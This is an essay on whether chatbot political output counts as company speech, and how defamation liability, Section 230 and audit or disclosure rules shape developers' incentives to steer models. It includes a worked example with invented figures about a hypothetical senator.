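Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic published its even-handedness results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI had published its test a month earlier. Both companies wanted federal customers, who could soon ask vendors for evidence of neutrality. But Anthropic had been training Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and reporting bias assessments since February 2025, before the order. Political pressure probably influenced when and how prominently the companies published their results more than their decision to pursue neutrality. They sell to people of both parties, and that business interest explains the decision better.

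Political pressure may also have changed the companies' announcements more than their models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes, in which only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. The Post's results support this too, since most models still leaned left a year after the order.

No court has yet issued a final ruling on whether political output that a company deliberately steered is the company's own speech. Any influence the law has had on developers has therefore come through their lawyers' predictions of what courts might decide. Meta's settlement with Starbuck ended a case that could have tested such predictions, though probably not on this question. Starbuck had sued over a false accusation, and a jury could have decided whether Meta was at fault without deciding whether the company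 may give its chatbot a political opinion.

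## What would each combination of answers reward?

A developer's lawyers have to plan for different possible court rulings on whether the government may control a chatbot's output and whether the company must pay when that output harms someone. The plausible combinations of rulings create four legal regimes.

Under a publisher regime, the output is the company's speech for both liability and political steering. The government may not dictate the output's politics, and the company is liable for defamation as a newspaper is. Volokh expects roughly this because he thinks the First Amendment protects the output but leaves defamation law in place. Lyons finds much the same protection without looking for a human speaker in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), and wants courts to weigh liability against its chilling effect on speech.

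Under a liability-only regime, the law treats a chatbot's words as the company's when they do harm, but the Constitution does not protect them as the company's opinion. The Munich ruling comes close to this. In the United States, such a regime might also mean that a politician suing for defamation has to prove only negligence instead of actual malice, because the actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment. State law could still keep the stricter rule.

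Under an immunity regime, the output counts as third-party content, so Section 230 bars most suits over it, while the First Amendment still protects the company's choices about the model. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* argues that developers have a right to build in an ideological bias and that most of them resemble the services Section 230 covers.

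A product regime treats the output as the behaviour of a product. A court asks whether a safer design was available, not what anybody at the company knew, and the government may regulate the output as it regulates other goods. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) gives the best precedent against treating output this way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a reference book had wrongly identified as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that a book's paper and print are a product but its ideas are not. Product liability has also traditionally covered injuries to people and property, so a court would have to extend it to cover harm to reputations.

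### Senator Hale under four regimes

Suppose Senator Hale is running for re-election against a challenger named Dunn. A developer can add a line to its system prompt telling the model to recommend Hale, train the model to treat candidates alike and test the result, or do neither. Whatever the developer chooses, the model occasionally makes up crimes, and Dunn may sue over a false accusation.

All the figures in this example are invented. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

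| | Recommend Hale | Train and test for neutrality | Change and measure nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Cost of training and testing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lost contracts | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that Dunn sues | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that he wins: publisher regime | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that he wins: liability-only regime | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that he wins: product regime | 70% | 20% | 60% |
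| Chance of a state penalty for slant | 50% | 5% | 20% |

A suit costs the company 2 to defend, plus 20 in damages if it loses. Under the immunity regime, suits end at once and cost nothing. The state penalty of 10 exists only under the liability-only and product regimes, where the example assumes a state has passed a law requiring political balance.

A model with instructions to favour Hale is more likely to disparage Dunn, so that choice attracts the most suits. Testing cuts the number of suits under every regime, but under the publisher regime it makes each remaining suit easier for Dunn to win, because a test report may prove that the company knew about an accusation. Under a negligence rule, the same report is mostly evidence that the company took care.

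In one cell, a company that recommends Hale under the publisher regime earns 8 and loses 3 in contracts. A suit would cost it 10 on average, with 2 going to lawyers and a 40% chance of paying another 20. Since the chance of a suit is 20%, the expected cost is 2, which leaves the company with 3.

| Regime | Recommend Hale | Train and test for neutrality | Change and measure nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
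| Publisher | **3.0** | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Liability-only | −2.8 | **0.3** | −3.0 |
| Immunity | **5.0** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | −3.2 | **0.2** | −3.4 |

Recommending Hale is the most rewarding option where the Constitution protects the company's choices, and neutrality is the most rewarding where it does not. Damages have little effect on this. Without the state penalty, recommending Hale would be worth 2.2 under the liability-only regime and 1.8 under the product regime, more than neutrality in both.

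The results are easy to reverse. Under the publisher regime, neutrality is better for the company if recommending Hale brings in less than 5.7 in extra sales, if lost contracts exceed 5.3, or if damages exceed about 53. Under the immunity regime, only customers matter, so neutrality is better only if extra sales fall below 4. The totals there change only slightly if the company must pay its full defence costs, which has become more likely since the Ninth Circuit limited early appeals. Recommending Hale becomes the better choice under the liability-only regime if the chance of a state penalty falls below 19%, and under the product regime if it falls below 16%.

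The penalty also depends on who writes the law. A legislature friendly to Hale could instead penalise criticism of her, which would make recommending her the safe choice. The listener's right might stop the crudest laws of that kind, but a developer could not count on it. Barthold advises readers who like the idea of government control to picture it in the hands of their enemies. So the regimes without protection favour neutrality only while the people in power want it.

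Changing and measuring nothing is never the best option in the table, but it can be better than testing. If neutrality added only 2 in sales, measuring nothing would be worth more than testing under the publisher and immunity regimes, but testing would still be worth more under the other two.

### Can a company have it both ways?

A developer would like both the protection of the publisher regime and the immunity of a platform. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected to a similar combination in social media law when he dissented from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear *Doe v. Snap, Inc.* (2024). A science teacher had groomed a 15-year-old boy through Snapchat, and the lower courts had held that Section 230 barred the boy's suit against the company. Thomas wrote that platforms claim users' content as their own First Amendment speech, then "argue the opposite" when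 somebody tries to hold them accountable.

Reid, in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap*, answers that a platform's choice of what to carry is its own speech and the posts are its users' speech, so the platform can claim the choice without claiming the posts. Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Hates on Section 230. Again*, adds that the platforms' position is not a trick, because Congress declared that they are not the speakers of other people's content.

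New York's Appellate Division went further in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). Survivors of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo and relatives of the victims had sued social media companies over the algorithms that recommended racist material to the gunman. The judges split 3–2, as Goldman notes in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. The majority held that Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection are "not mutually exclusive" and that the companies had both. Even if the recommendations were the companies' own speech, as they would be under *Anderson*, the majority thought *Moody* would protect them, which it called a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition. The plaintiffs appealed, and TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* describes a brief urging New York's highest court to uphold the ruling.

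The companies could win whether the racist material was their own speech or someone else's, because the plaintiffs conceded that it was lawful. With a false accusation, Section 230 can end the suit if the words are someone else's, but if they are the company's own, the First Amendment gives it only the defences a newspaper has. Like a newspaper, the company can consistently claim First Amendment protection for its speech and still be liable for some of it.

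Reid's distinction helps a developer when its chatbot quotes a news article, because the developer can claim the choice of article as its own and attribute the quoted words to the newspaper. It fails for a sentence the model composed, because there is no separate text to disclaim. The James Madison Institute's combination of answers is weak here, because a developer would contradict itself if it told one court that Grok's answer on immigration was its own expression and told another that the same answer was information from somebody else.

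Some other pairs of positions are compatible. A company can call its app a product when it means the age checks and call the answers speech when it means the words. It can also defend its users' right to read an answer without claiming to have spoken. In *Garcia*, the mother's lawyers wrote that "Defendants cannot have it both ways", according to Bomboy, but Character Technologies was relying largely on its users' rights.

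xAI is the company most often accused of changing its story. Its Colorado complaint stresses how much a developer controls. xAI gives the example of an engineer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. It adds that a system prompt can tell a model to be "conservative, neutral, or liberal". The same year, xAI sued one of its own users, a South Carolina man it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of children. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out that plaintiffs elsewhere, including a British member of parliament and the city of Baltimore, want xAI to answer for what Grok generates.

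The positions do not conflict, although the timing is awkward. xAI accuses the man of breaking its terms of service, much as a printer that also publishes its own newspaper could sue a customer who lied to get illegal pictures printed. According to KQED, xAI's motions in the San José case over Grok's images concern where to hear the case, whether to pause it and whether the plaintiffs may use pseudonyms. None of these depends on whose speech the images are. A conflict would arise if Grok produced a defamatory statement about a politician while following a political instruction and xAI then argued that the words were the user's.

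Courts tolerate some inconsistency. A party may argue in the alternative within a single case, for example that the output is not the company's and that, if it is, nobody was at fault. But under a doctrine called judicial estoppel, a party that has won a case with one position may not win another with the opposite one. xAI has not won in Colorado, so the doctrine would not bind it yet. A plaintiff could still offer the basketball example to a jury as xAI's own account of how closely developers control their models.

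Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes dividing responsibility among the people who set the training objective, train the model, deploy it, prompt it and oversee it afterwards, instead of searching for a single speaker. Each person's share depends on how specific and foreseeable their intention was. Whoever wrote the line about Hale would bear most of the responsibility for the recommendation, and a user who tricked the model into accusing Dunn would bear much of the responsibility for the accusation. This is a sensible way to divide damages. It is less useful for deciding what the Constitution protects, because an engineer who intentionally trains a model to predict the next word expresses nothing about either candidate by doing so.

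### Does liability discourage steering?

The threat of lawsuits could lead a company to steer its model's political answers more carefully instead of keeping the model out of politics. Defamation law punishes false statements of fact, and a developer can favour Hale without making any. It could tell the model to praise her record and never mention Dunn. If that halved the chance of a suit, recommending Hale under the publisher regime would be worth 4.0 to the developer instead of 3.0.

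Tone predicts a different response. Since a developer cannot read every answer in advance, it may resort to "closing off whole subjects from user inquiry". In the example, suppose refusing to discuss any candidate costs 1 in lost sales and avoids every suit and penalty. Under the liability-only and product regimes, refusing would then leave the developer better off than measuring nothing. If neutrality attracted only 2 in extra sales, refusing would also leave it better off than testing under those regimes.

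The most serious objection to relying on damages is that developers can avoid liability by making their chatbots refuse to discuss candidates. A chatbot that refuses to talk about Hale and Dunn doesn't steer anybody, but it is useless to a voter who wants to compare them. The developers that blocked names and sent election questions to a search engine have already found this option attractive. Liability probably discourages the crudest steering, such as an instruction to smear an opponent, but has little effect on an instruction to be kind to a friend.

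### Does protection encourage it?

In the example, the developer that steers with full protection earns the largest reward, but only because the example assumes that enough customers want a partisan chatbot. In the Stanford and Dartmouth survey, however, users preferred neutral answers even to ones that favoured their own party. If recommending Hale brought in no extra sales, the developer would lose 5 a year by doing so under the publisher regime, compared with a gain of 0.7 from staying neutral.

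However, customers may not notice a secret line in the prompt, because a user who asks about Hale has no other answer to compare with the one they get. The line might therefore lose the company few sales. Some owners also want influence more than revenue. In the example, an owner who thought helping Hale was worth more than $5.7 million a year would order the line even if it attracted no customers. Wealthy donors regularly spend more than that on a single Senate race, even though voters recognise the advertisements they buy as advertisements.

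Protection also gives a neutral developer a defence against a governor who wants praise, a benefit the table leaves out. It therefore shields neutral output as well as slanted output from the state. Whether protection increases steering overall depends on whether the developer fears officials or customers more. It probably changes little for a company with a mass market and no political ambitions, but it removes the main outside restraint on a company whose owner has strong views.

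### Do fault rules reward ignorance?

In *Doe v. Snap*, Snap argued that if courts held it liable for protecting users imperfectly, it "would have been better off if it had never made any efforts", according to Education Week's *Student Says Snapchat Enabled Teacher's Abuse. Supreme Court Won't Hear His Case* (2024). The invented figures for the publisher regime reflect the same incentive, since Dunn has a 20% chance of beating a developer that tested its model and only a 5% chance of beating one that did not.

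A single letter can remove this advantage. Suppose Dunn sends the company the false accusation along with court records that disprove it, and the company does nothing. He is now angry and has good evidence, so his chance of suing might be 50% and his chance of winning 60%. The value of measuring nothing then drops from −0.3 to −7.0, far below every other figure in the example. Tone, who opposes most of this liability, accepts that repeated warnings could strengthen a claim that the harm was foreseeable, though he doubts that they create a duty of care.

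But Dunn can't write to the company until he learns of the accusation, and perhaps only one user has seen it. A company that never tests its model is therefore safe until a friend, a customer or a reporter tells the victim, which may never happen. Companies gain more from not testing when victims rarely learn what the model wrote about them.

The objection hardly applies to political slant. Dunn can prove to the company that he was never convicted of a crime, but he has no records to send it that would prove its model is 10 points too favourable to Hale's party. Unless the state penalises slant itself, a developer that does not want to know its model's slant can stay ignorant of it with almost no legal risk.

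### Remedies aimed at the steering

Since damages mostly don't address political slant, a legislature that cares about it might require companies to reveal or correct it. The simplest rule would make them publish their system prompts. Reporters, Dunn and anyone else could then read the line about Hale, and customers who disliked it could leave. In an election case, the published line would make it harder for the company to claim a neutral business purpose, though it would be consistent with a claim to be acting as the press.

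A developer could get around the rule by moving the preference into training. xAI's complaint lists the places where a developer can hide a preference: the choice of training text, the model answers written for fine-tuning, the rubrics for human raters, and filters that check the output before the user sees it. Even an honest prompt can mislead. The published instructions for Grok 4.1 tell it to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions, but readers can't tell from that line which way Grok's answers lean.

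Publishing prompts works best against sudden, secret edits, such as the two that xAI blamed on employees in 2025. A rule requiring a dated log of every change, whatever its subject, would catch those edits without singling out politics. The log would still compel speech, but it would be easier to defend in court than a rule covering only political instructions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises policymakers to assume that AI models will get a high level of First Amendment protection, but it finds clear precedent for software rules that do not depend on content.

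Outside audits test a chatbot's answers, so they can detect a slant wherever the developer put it, as well as one that nobody intended. Reporters and academics already run them without asking permission. But an audit cannot show who wanted the result, and it needs a definition of neutrality that half the country may reject. If a state chose that definition, it would be close to deciding what balanced speech is. It could instead require companies to let several independent groups test the version of the model that the public uses, with its real system prompt, and leave each group to defend its own definition. Such access would have settled at least part of the argument over the Washington Post's results, because the Post had used its own prompt.

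Audits would also keep companies from choosing to measure nothing, but companies would still fear their own test reports. Evidence law offers a partial fix. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of the company's negligence, partly so that companies will not be afraid to make repairs. A legislature could protect test reports in a similar way, provided the company corrected a false accusation within, say, 30 days of finding it.

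A duty to act on notice suits false facts best. Hilbert compares it to a case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise their child after learning that the child had bullied someone online. The comparison supports the duty but understates the work involved, because parents supervise a few children, while a developer may receive complaints about millions of answers. Colorado's original AI law had a useful filter for complaints. It required developers to report discrimination to the attorney general if they received a "credible report" that it had occurred, so a complaint without evidence would not have been enough.

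Lawmakers could adapt that idea to steering. If somebody produced credible evidence of a hidden political instruction, as Grok's users did in February 2025, the company would have to state within a few days whether the instruction existed, when it took effect and who approved it. Nobody would have to decide where the political centre lies to check those facts. The duty would expose the line about Hale soon after the first leak. It would do nothing about a model whose answers favoured her because of its training, since the company could truthfully say that it had given no such instruction.
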